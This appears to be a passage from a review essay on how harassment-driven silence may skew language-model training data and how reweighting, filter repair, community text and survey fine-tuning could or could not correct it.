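The most direct way to test whether training text affects the opinions a model expresses is to train copies of one model on different texts. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers assembled six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from Reddit, and the same three from news sites. They removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful, so the collections differed mostly in ordinary opinion. They further pretrained each copy on one collection, then tested it on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

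Models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit text. Most changes were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. This difference is relevant because harassment affects what people post more than what newspapers print. Training for longer and on more text did not push the scores to the extremes.

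Since the copies started out identical, the text must have caused the differences between them. But the experiment differs greatly from what harassment does to a corpus. Each copy's extra text came entirely from one side, whereas when harassed people stop posting, a mixed corpus loses a small part of one side's text. The experiment also used RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words and is very unlike a modern chatbot.

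Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used a more recent model and included post-training. They gave copies of Llama 2 13b, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese, further pretraining on different Chinese documents. One copy was trained on news articles that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media with similar dates and topics, and a third on random web pages. All then had standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The unscripted articles and the web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so, which shows that part of the scripted articles' effect comes from training on more Chinese.

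The same research helps explain how a small share of a corpus can matter. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of a large open corpus shared long passages with scripted or state-curated news. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the figure was between 3% and 24%. A group that writes 1% of all text may write a quarter of the text on some subject, and a model's answers on that subject will depend mostly on the group's share of that text. Harassment that silenced the group could then greatly change those answers while hardly affecting the corpus as a whole.

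However, Waight and colleagues added text rather than removing it. They added it at the end of pretraining, to a model that knew little Chinese, which probably made the effect larger. They say they can't tell how closely this resembles commercial training. For commercial models, they have only indirect evidence. Human raters judged GPT-3.5's answers about China to be more favourable in Chinese than in English 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language if the press there was less free. This fits the experiment, but countries with a censored press differ from others in many ways.

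Adding text doesn't always have much effect. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that further training on text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Turkish improved models' accuracy in simulating the values of speakers of those languages by only about 1.6% on average, and accuracy fell on some questions. Text in a language may contain little about the values a survey measures, or may express the values of people unlike the respondents.

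Researchers have run controlled experiments on underrepresentation, though with an image system rather than a chatbot. In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) trained a system to place similar pictures close together in an abstract space. They then removed 99% of the pictures in one category and trained it again. When cars were scarce, the average distance between cars and trucks fell to 78% of what it had been, and deer moved towards horses in the same way. The system represented the scarce category as more like the most similar common one. If language models behave the same way, they might portray a small religious group as more like a larger one, rather than leave it out.

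The paper also examines online biographies from Common Crawl. In these, the system placed female attorneys slightly closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys. The researchers did not change the number of women in this case, and words such as "she" may have contributed to the result, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the picture results.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found almost the opposite in classifiers that sort people into categories. Removing some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data hardly changed a standard measure of fairness. On two of the datasets, removing the whole group slightly narrowed the gap between groups. Removal had a larger effect on a dataset in which the group had made up nearly half of the examples.

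This is good evidence that a group with less data doesn't always get worse results. A classifier can learn a rule from the majority's data if the same rule predicts the outcome for everybody. The evidence is less reassuring about opinions, because when a group disagrees with the majority, the majority's text contains the group's opinion only where other people have reported it.

### Comparing open corpora with their models

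Repeatedly training a large model from scratch would cost too much, so some researchers compare existing models with the corpora behind them. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, they had answers from eight models and at least 1,500 Americans, and they searched five corpora for relevant documents. Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models, then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision.

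The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the documents in Dolma, the corpus they were pretrained on. Their answers did not correlate significantly with public opinion, and a formal test confirmed that they matched the corpus more closely. The study's results for other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B agreed about as well with Democrats as with a corpus similar to its own, while BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not significantly match any of the corpora. GPT-4o matched several corpora better than it matched public opinion, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what it was trained on.

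The gap between Dolma and the public probably has little to do with harassment. Lawyers, journalists and campaigners presumably write much of the online text about Supreme Court cases, and they would be an unrepresentative sample of Americans even without harassment.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found an even closer match, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's positions and those in its training corpus. They sampled documents from the corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia and used other language models to label each document's position on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They also asked Olmo, Falcon and Pythia whether they agreed with 239 political statements, collecting 2,160 answers to each.

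That is a high correlation, but it is based on eight issues, and for Pythia it was not significant. The corpora were also nearly identical politically, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon would probably match Olmo's corpus almost as well as its own. To show that a model's opinions come from its particular corpus, researchers would need corpora with different politics. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as a correlation that doesn't establish a cause. Together with Feng's experiment, it makes it likely that the corpus affects a model's opinions, but neither study can show how far those opinions would move if one group wrote 5% less.

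### Why models lean left

The post-trained models that Santurkar and colleagues studied were closest to liberals, and Ceron and colleagues found that models supported left-leaning policies on most issues. This is hard to explain if harassment mostly silences women, minorities and their supporters, because models should then lean towards the people who dislike them. Bender and colleagues did expect training data to over-represent white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views. A left lean is also unexpected given Fladmoe and Nadim's Norwegian survey, where one analysis found that harassment targets on the far left were the most likely to become cautious.

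Post-training is part of the reason. In the first set of post-training examples for Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus. Only 2.6% of these examples leaned left or right, so a small part of the post-training text might have a noticeable effect. The raters whose preferences shape a model may also be younger and better educated than the public.

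But post-training can't be the whole explanation. In the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents already outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1, and Olmo's base model leaned in the same direction as its later versions. The classifier used to label the documents was also more likely to miss left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. Even if harassment has removed some text from these corpora, what remains isn't mostly right-wing.

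Harassment may still have removed some left-leaning text, since a corpus that leans left could have leaned further left without the abuse. Harassment also silences people on the right, and the two losses may partly cancel out. Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents can't show whether harassment changed the balance, for the same reason that counting authors couldn't.

The political scale also doesn't distinguish between supporting a group and representing its views. Many of the left-leaning documents were about gender equality or the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, and people outside these groups may have written many of them. A model trained on such documents could favour equal rights for disabled people, for instance, but reflect little of what disabled people think about anything else.

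### When outsiders write about a group

When a group's members post less, other people write a larger share of the text about them. Suppose a corpus would have held 100 posts about a group, 40 of them by its members. If the members write half as much, 20 of the remaining 80 posts are theirs, so their share falls from 40% to 25%. If abusers also add 20 posts about the group, the members' share falls to 20%. A model can then learn as much about the group as before, but more of it from people outside the group.

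Something similar happens in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. Uyghurs may well write these articles, but the state decides what they publish. Censorship, poverty and a lack of websites could all produce such a figure without any online harassment.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested whether models describe groups the way outsiders do. They recruited 3,200 Americans and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from each group's perspective, and measured whether the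 models' answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

Each identity had 24 comparisons on what it is like to belong to the group (six similarity measures for each of four models) and 48 on political subjects. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | What life is like in the group | Political opinions |
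|---|---|---|
| White person | 96% | 31% |
| Person with impaired vision | 75% | 56% |
| Non-binary person | 67% | 67% |

When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might well write this, but people with impaired vision presumably have views on immigration that are unrelated to their eyesight.

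Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by the way people write online. A post rarely states its author's identity, so when the words "non-binary person" appear, the author is often somebody else. White people seldom mention being white, while others have more reason to bring it up. The pattern could therefore arise even if nobody had withdrawn, and harassment can hardly explain the result for white people. If members of a group did withdraw, the problem would get worse for that group, but the study didn't vary the training text, so it can't show by how much.

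In the same study, when the researchers replaced the words "Black man" with names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to what Black participants had written. Names often appear next to what a person wrote, whereas labels such as "Black man" often appear when people write about somebody else. The result suggests that some of the missing perspective is in the training data, so a poor portrayal can come from the prompt as well as from a shortage of text.

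The models also understated the differences within each group. On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 from people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. The models' answers about being non-binary often included complaints that others ignored the speaker's pronouns, while some human participants explained that they used "he" as well as "they".

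Wang and colleagues blame pretraining for this flattening, arguing that the loss rewards the most likely answer. That is doubtful, because the loss is lowest when a model reproduces the full range of answers in its training text. All four models they tested had also gone through some form of post-training. When Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models with their base versions, where those were available, the base versions gave much more varied answers. Flattening therefore seems to come largely from post-training, so restoring a group's posts to the training data might not fix it. When models portray a group as outsiders do, the cause is more likely to be the text itself.

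Later work has found similar portrayals. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models often describe Black people in terms of resilience and non-binary people mainly in terms of their gender, though how often depends on the wording of the prompt. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that some models link non-binary identities with a personality trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Either result could come from text written by people outside these groups, but neither paper traces the descriptions to particular documents.

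### Detoxification and minority language

Harassment can also affect models without making anyone post less, because the abuse itself becomes training data for systems meant to remove it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) studied four methods of making GPT-2 less offensive. One trained the model further on harmless comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer or select its output. All four relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. As with the toxicity filters for pretraining text, many of the toxic comments contained words such as "gay" and "Muslim", and labellers who don't know African American Language (AAL) tend to mistake it for abuse. The methods therefore steered the model away from these words and AAL as well as from insults.

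The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With one of the methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority.

Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAL as on white-aligned English, probably because its training data contained less AAL. At moderate settings, the same method roughly doubled perplexity on both varieties, so the ratio barely changed. But with another method at its highest setting, the ratio grew to almost 400. Human judges also found that detoxified models continued AAL tweets less well than white-aligned English tweets, and were especially likely to change the subject.

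Because this experiment compared the same model before and after detoxification, it gives unusually clear evidence that detoxification can make a model worse at a group's language even when the pretraining corpus stays the same. However, GPT-2 is old, and the exact numbers are a poor guide to current chatbots, which learn to avoid abuse mainly through other kinds of post-training.

More recent models can still treat speakers of minority varieties unfairly, even if they understand those varieties. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked models to rate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch spoken by people from many ethnic backgrounds, against standard Dutch. Most of the models showed strong stereotypes, above all about social class, where the two varieties' ratings differed by more than 40 units on average. These stereotypes may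 come from what outsiders write about Straattaal, from a shortage of text by its speakers, or from post-training, and ratings by finished models can't distinguish between these causes.

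## Whether reweighting or curation can correct the skew

Developers can change how much existing text counts in training (reweighting) or choose which text goes into the corpus (curation). Reweighting can restore a group's share of the text, but if the members who stopped posting thought differently from those who continued, it can't recover their opinions. Someone would have to ask them, and no developer is known to have done this with people whom harassment had silenced.

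### What a weight restores

The usual weight for a group's text is

weight = target share / observed share

In the earlier example, a group would have written 20 of 100 posts, but half of its members who held opinion V stopped posting, which left the group with 14 of 94. Its share is now 14.9% and its target is 20%, so its posts get a weight of 0.20/0.149, or 1.34, and everyone else's posts get 0.80/0.851, or 0.94. A developer can multiply each post's contribution to the loss by its weight, or sample posts in proportion to their weights.

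| | Without harassment | After members withdraw | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of all text | 20% | 14.9% | 20% |
| V's share of the group's text | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Group's statements of V, as a share of all text | 12% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Group's other posts, as a share of all text | 8% | 8.5% | 11.4% |

The weights recover less than half of the lost statements of V. They also push the group's other posts, which were close to their proper share before the correction, well above it, as the last row shows. This happens because the weights assign the absent members' share of the text to everyone in the group who still posts, including people who disagree with the absent members. If 30% of posts from outside the group also express V, the correction raises V's share of the whole corpus from 31.9% to only 32.6%, compared with 36% without harassment.

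Weighting the group's statements of V by 1.88 and its other posts by 0.94 would solve the problem. But to calculate those weights, the developer would have to know that 60% of the group's posts would have expressed V, which the corpus no longer shows.

### When reweighting works

Reweighting works if, within each group, the people who post hold the same mix of views as the people who don't. Dividing people into smaller groups can make this more likely. Suppose that without abuse, a group's younger members would have written 10 posts, 8 of them expressing view V, and its older members another 10, 4 of them expressing V. Abuse then silences half of the younger members, regardless of their views, and none of the older ones. V's share of the group's posts falls from 60% to 53% (8 of 15). Counting each remaining younger member's posts twice brings it back to 60%, because the younger members who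 stayed hold the same mix of views as those who left.

If people leave because of a view they hold, reweighting by age group doesn't correct the skew. The activists and doctors who were abused for what they had said are closer to this case. If everyone who holds a view leaves, its observed share is zero and stays zero under any weighting.

Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, tested weighting on a similar problem. They trained models to predict how Germans voted in 2017, using only one kind of respondent from a national election survey: students (6% of the sample), residents of the eastern state of Thuringia (5%) or unemployed people (2%). They compared the predictions with the votes that a random fifth of all respondents reported. For three standard statistical classifiers, they also tried giving more weight to people whose combination of traits,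 such as age, income and attitude to immigration, was rarer in the training sample than in the full survey.

Across 18 comparisons, the weights brought the predicted vote shares closer to the real ones 8 times and moved them further away 10 times, mostly by small amounts. For one classifier trained on students, the share of the vote assigned to the wrong party fell from 29.5% to 28.2%. Holtdirk and colleagues note that students may vote differently from other people with the same recorded traits, for instance because of their friends. A student sample also contains very few voters of some kinds, such as people in their sixties.

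Skew from harassment could be harder to correct than skew in samples that researchers chose by occupation or place. People who stop posting after abuse select themselves out of the data, and their opinions may be part of why they stop.

### Applying weights to real text

Most posts don't state who wrote them, so a developer would have to guess. Suppose software recognises 80% of the group's 14 posts and wrongly attributes 5% of the other 80 posts to the group. It labels about 15 posts as the group's, and more than a quarter of these are by outsiders. If the developer weights the labelled posts to make up 20% of the data, the group's real share rises from 14.9% to 17.6%. Real classifiers can be much less accurate. Most of the C4 documents labelled as African American Language (AAL) probably contained none, so giving them extra weight would mostly boost other text, such as lists of search terms.

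Large weights also repeat the same text many times. A weight of 1.34 repeats very little, but documents labelled as AAL make up 0.07% of C4 and only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, so a developer would have to use each such document in FineWeb-Edu about 78 times to match their share of C4. The copies would add no new opinions, and a model is more likely to memorise a post that it sees many times. The developer could instead discard other people's text. In the example with V, deleting 24 of the other 80 posts would raise the group's share to 20%, but V would still account for 43% of the group's text.

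Reweighting can lose its effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell pictures of cats from dogs, and made mistakes on one animal count up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many new pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weightings made no visible difference.

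Reweighting probably loses its effect as a large network trains because weights matter only when a model must accept some mistakes to avoid others. A large network can eventually classify every training picture correctly, after which there are no mistakes to weigh against each other. Further training widens the margin between the two classes, and that margin depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a mathematical account of this effect.

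Removing pictures of one animal changed the results, and giving the remaining pictures more weight did not undo the change. If text behaves the same way, missing posts would affect a model, and reweighting the remaining posts would not correct the effect.

Weights probably keep their effect in ordinary pretraining, which differs from these experiments in two ways. First, a model may see most of its text only once or a few times. When Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model, on whether two sentences mean the same thing, the influence of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers normally stop after three or four. Second, different people finish the same sentence differently, so predicting the next word involves trade-offs that remain however long training lasts. In the earlier example of opinions on a new law, doubling the weight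 of "unfair" moves its best probability from 20% to 33%. Weights are more likely to lose their effect when a developer repeats a small collection many times, which is what a large weight for rare text requires.

Some techniques that keep a network's internal values small restore part of reweighting's effect. But as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes, how much they restore depends on settings unrelated to the weights given to training examples, so a developer who sets a target of 20% can't be sure of reaching it.

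### Automatic mixing of sources

Developers already reweight text, but by source and not by author. They decide, for instance, how much of the training text should come from Wikipedia, books or the open web. DoReMi, a method that researchers at Google and Stanford University published in 2023, makes this choice automatically:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model and keep comparing its loss on each source with the reference model's. The difference is the excess loss, a sign of how much the second model still has to learn from that source.
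3. Raise the weights of the sources with the largest excess loss as training goes on.
4. Average the weights over the whole run and use them to sample text for a much larger model.

The main part of the third step is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × excess loss)

where η sets the size of each adjustment. With two equally weighted sources, excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 and an η of 1, a single adjustment changes the mixture from 50–50 to about 55–45. The comparison with a reference model stops the method from favouring text that no model could predict, such as random strings of characters.

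This procedure optimises prediction without considering who wrote the text. A forum that lost half its members could gain or lose weight, depending on whether the remaining posts were harder or easier to learn from. Weighting whole sources is also too coarse to correct the skew. Raising Wikipedia's weight, for instance, trains the model on more text with the same gender imbalance among its authors.

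A developer could apply the same idea to groups of people. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled how a group of users can shrink when a system serves it badly. They proposed a training method that limits the worst error for any group above a chosen size, without needing to know who belongs to it. This could make a model better at predicting how a minority writes, but the model would still learn only from the members who post.

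### Repairing filters

Better filters can recover text that people did write but that existing filters removed. The simplest fix is to drop a filter. Without its list of banned words, the C4 dataset would contain more African American Language (AAL), but also more pornography and abuse.

Another fix is to give a classifier more examples of harmless speech. Twitter's model for detecting mildly abusive posts was trained on too many abusive uses of words such as "gay", because the company deliberately collected tweets that the existing model scored highly or that users were likely to report. Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the affected words to a training set of about 515,000. For each word, they measured how reliably the model scored harmless tweets containing the word below abusive tweets without it. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the gap between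 the best and worst words narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

But the results improved for some words and got worse for others. The researchers could not find out why, and they call the gains in fairness minimal. Part of the difficulty may be that these words appear in abuse more often than most. Human raters judged more than one in six of the added tweets abusive, compared with about one in fifty in Twitter's sample of tweets weighted by views. Some raters may also have mistaken reclaimed slurs for insults, in which case the extra examples would have taught the model to make the same mistake.

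A classifier's score can depend heavily on a single word. In *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* (2025), Chance and Chang studied about 1,700 tweets containing the n-word from Black Twitter, an informal network of Black users. When they disguised the word's spelling, as users often do to avoid moderation, the tweets' average identity-attack score on Detoxify, a popular classifier, fell by 30.7%. Filtering a corpus with such a classifier would therefore favour people who have learned to disguise their words over people who write the same thing plainly.

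In a small survey for the same paper, 80% of respondents said that people outside the group should never use the word. A filter that uses only the text can't identify who wrote it. A language model is also outside the group, so people who want filters to keep their posts may not want a model to copy how they speak. A developer could keep these posts in the pretraining corpus and use post-training to discourage the model from repeating the word, though some detoxification methods have made models worse at minority language.

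### Text from the communities themselves

Developers can also seek out a group's writing. Felkner, Jang and colleagues tested this with text about queer people. For *WinoQueer* (2023), they asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about queer people, so the ideal score is 50.

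The researchers then made two copies of each of 16 models and trained one further on about 119,000 news articles and the other on 4.3 million tweets. The two collections contained similar numbers of sentences. The last column of the table shows how far the models were above or below the ideal on average, calculated from their individual scores.

| Further training | Average score | Average distance from 50 |
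|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| News articles | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| Tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

The tweets look almost perfect in the middle column only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Half of the models ended up below 50, meaning they associated the stereotypes more strongly with straight or cisgender people. The largest version of GPT-2 fell from 66.2 to 36.7. Judged by distance from 50, tweets still did better than news, but by a much smaller margin.

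Felkner and colleagues attribute the advantage of tweets to direct input from the community. That is plausible, but they found the tweets by searching for bill numbers and hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, and did not check who wrote them. Many may have come from allies, and searching for such hashtags selects people who campaign in public. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the training helped much less with stereotypes about smaller groups, such as non-binary and asexual people.

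The test measures prejudice against a group, so it doesn't show whether a model reflects that group's views. A model that no longer links lesbians with sin may still be unable to describe what lesbians think about housing or taxes.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared the opinions expressed by OpinionGPT with those of real people. OpinionGPT is a model with a separate add-on for each of several groups, each trained on text from a matching Reddit community, such as r/AskAGerman. For all ten groups tested, its answers to 193 World Values Survey questions were closer to the real answers than those of the same model without the add-ons. For eight of the groups, it also did better than that model did when told to answer as a member of the group. It did less well for Middle Eastern and older people, possibly because few of them write on Reddit.

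OpinionGPT was much worse at reproducing how opinions fit together. In real surveys, groups that care more about family may also care more about respect for authority. Williams and colleagues calculated such relationships for every pair of questions with ordered answers, then correlated each model's pattern with the real one. The correlation was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the model that only received an instruction, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents. OpinionGPT can therefore give plausible answers to separate questions without reproducing the outlook that connects them. This is only one small model, and because the calculation compares ten groups, it doesn't show how opinions combine within individuals.

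Public forums, like the rest of the web, are missing the people who stopped posting. Commissioned writing could avoid this. An organisation could pay members of a group, including some who have left public sites, to write privately about subjects they choose. These volunteers might not represent the silent members well, but the organisation could ask those who had left why they stopped posting. It could also compare their opinions with those of members who still post, to begin measuring how selection skews the group's public posts.

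### Training on survey answers

Pollsters can reach people who never post, and nobody sends a respondent threats for choosing option B. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used such answers as training data. They took 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans defined by traits such as region, education and party. They trained four models to predict how each group's answers were distributed, by minimising

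loss = Σ h × log(h/m)

The sum runs over the possible answers, h is the proportion of the group that chose each answer, and m is the probability the model gave it. If 60% of a group hold V and the model predicts 43%, the loss is about 0.058. The loss is zero only when the model predicts 60%, so this training can correct the figure that reweighting left unchanged.

Training reduced the distance between predicted and real survey answers by at least 32% for each of the four models, on topics that were not in the training data. For the largest, Llama 3 70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Predicting an even spread of answers would have given a distance of 0.178. A fresh sample of real respondents would have given about 0.031, so training removed about two fifths of the model's error above that level. The models also improved on a survey by a different organisation.

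It is less clear whether this recovers views missing from the web. In a test on one of the models, predictions for groups left out of the training improved almost as much as predictions for groups included in it. For example, the training data had no breakdown by age, yet the model became much better at predicting the answers of people under 30 and over 65. A quarter of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models to make better use of what they had already learned from ordinary text. If so, the training could restore a view that had disappeared from the web only if a pollster had asked about it.

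Holtdirk and colleagues' study of German voters supports the same conclusion. Language models trained only on students' survey answers predicted the national vote better than standard classifiers, weighted or unweighted. The researchers attribute this to the models combining the students' answers with knowledge of other voters from pretraining. Models trained on the unemployed, the smallest sample, had no such advantage. The method can fill gaps in a survey with information from the web about the missing voters, so it can't fill gaps in the web itself in the same way.

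Survey answers also leave out most of what people put in a post. A model may learn that 60% of a group hold V without being trained on any member's explanation of why. Suh and colleagues tested predictions about named groups, so their results are little evidence of what a model would write when nobody mentions the group.

The format of the training data also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes an experiment that trains models on each group's majority answer, using only questions where two groups' majorities differ, such as 200 where the two parties disagree. This suits a study of how training changes a model's values, but it would represent a group poorly. V's share would go from 43% to 100%, and the training data would leave out the 40% who disagree.

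Suh and colleagues report results for an older method, Modular Pluralism, which trains separate models on different communities' text and combines their output. Its error rate in identifying groups' most common answers was 55.6%, compared with 72.7% for the underlying model. But it matched the full range of groups' answers much worse than simply spreading answers evenly would, with a distance of 0.285 compared with 0.178.

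Models without special training are an unreliable substitute for people who have fallen silent. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), a Pew Research Center report by Smith and colleagues, found that synthetic respondents gave poor estimates of public opinion, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that they also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. *AlignSurvey* (2025) likewise reports that general-purpose models fail to reproduce survey results reliably, particularly for underrepresented groups. A developer who filled the gaps in a corpus with text from simulated members of the missing groups would risk adding the largest errors for the groups with the least real text.

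### Consent, exposure and labels

Collecting more text from a harassed group can put its members at risk. People on Black Twitter agreed to post in public, but as Chance and Chang point out, they did not agree to have outsiders circulate their jokes without context. Some organise politically there, so a tweet that strangers can trace may make its author a target. Chance and Chang recommend removing account names, replies and locations before anyone analyses or shares such data. This helps, but searching for the exact words of a public post may still lead to its author.

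Using private text is harder to justify, because people who move to a closed group after abuse have chosen who can read what they write. A developer who copies the group's messages to improve representation overrides that choice. A model trained on them might also repeat a memorised message to the people its writer was avoiding.

Researchers who ask a community for permission still have to decide who can give it. Chance and Chang cite interviews in which Black Twitter users said that research on them by white people "seemed colonizing". Chance, who takes part in Black Twitter, questions whether even Black researchers have a right to study it. Chance and Chang stress that no single researcher can represent a whole community, and they want community members involved at every stage. That is much less practical for a crawl of billions of pages than for a study of 1,700 tweets.

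Reweighting by group also requires a record of who belongs to which group. Yee and colleagues list several dangers of such records: companies may misuse them, guesses about identity can be insulting or rest on stereotypes, and the categories may come to seem more natural than they are. A leaked list of trans people's accounts would also help anyone who wanted to harass them. Yee and colleagues avoided the problem by working with words, but a method that never identifies a group can't set the group's share of a corpus. They accept that demographic data is sometimes necessary. People could volunteer it privately for a limited study, but a company that guessed the identity of everyone in a crawl would be taking a much larger risk.

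### Who sets the target

Reweighting requires a target share for each group, and the population used to set it can matter more than any effect of harassment. Black Americans are 14.2% of the US population but about 0.6% of the world's. A developer of an English-language model could defend either figure as the target, or a share based on English speakers or the model's expected users.

None of these would correct for harassment alone. That would require setting the group's target to the share it would have written without abuse, which depends on the participation ratio. In the example, a ratio of 0.7 implies a target of 20% and a weight of 1.34. If the ratio were 0.9 and the group still had 14 of the 94 posts, the target would be 16.3% and the weight 1.09. Studies of withdrawal are too imprecise for a developer to choose between these ratios. Someone would also have to decide which groups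 qualify, since abuse silences people on opposite sides of the same argument.

A more basic objection is that a corpus need not mirror a population. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe needs the evidence, not a sample of public opinion. An exact mirror would also reproduce the population's prejudices in proportion, and Bender and colleagues criticised web text partly for the misogyny it contains. A model can describe a rare opinion accurately if it is trained on enough good examples, however small their share of the corpus.

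This objection is strong against proportional targets but weaker as a defence of existing corpora, because developers already choose what to over-represent when they filter and mix text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier left almost no documents labelled as AAL, and nobody had decided that this was the right amount. The objection also assumes that enough good examples exist. If everyone who holds a view has stopped writing about it, a model has little to learn from except what other people say about them.

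A developer could therefore aim to include enough text by people who hold a view for a model to explain it as they would, rather than a set proportion of such text. This doesn't require counting how many authors hold each view, and the web probably already has enough text for many views. Where it doesn't, someone has to commission new text or make it safer to post. Reports of harassment to Twitter may have made posting safer, since they raised targets' activity.
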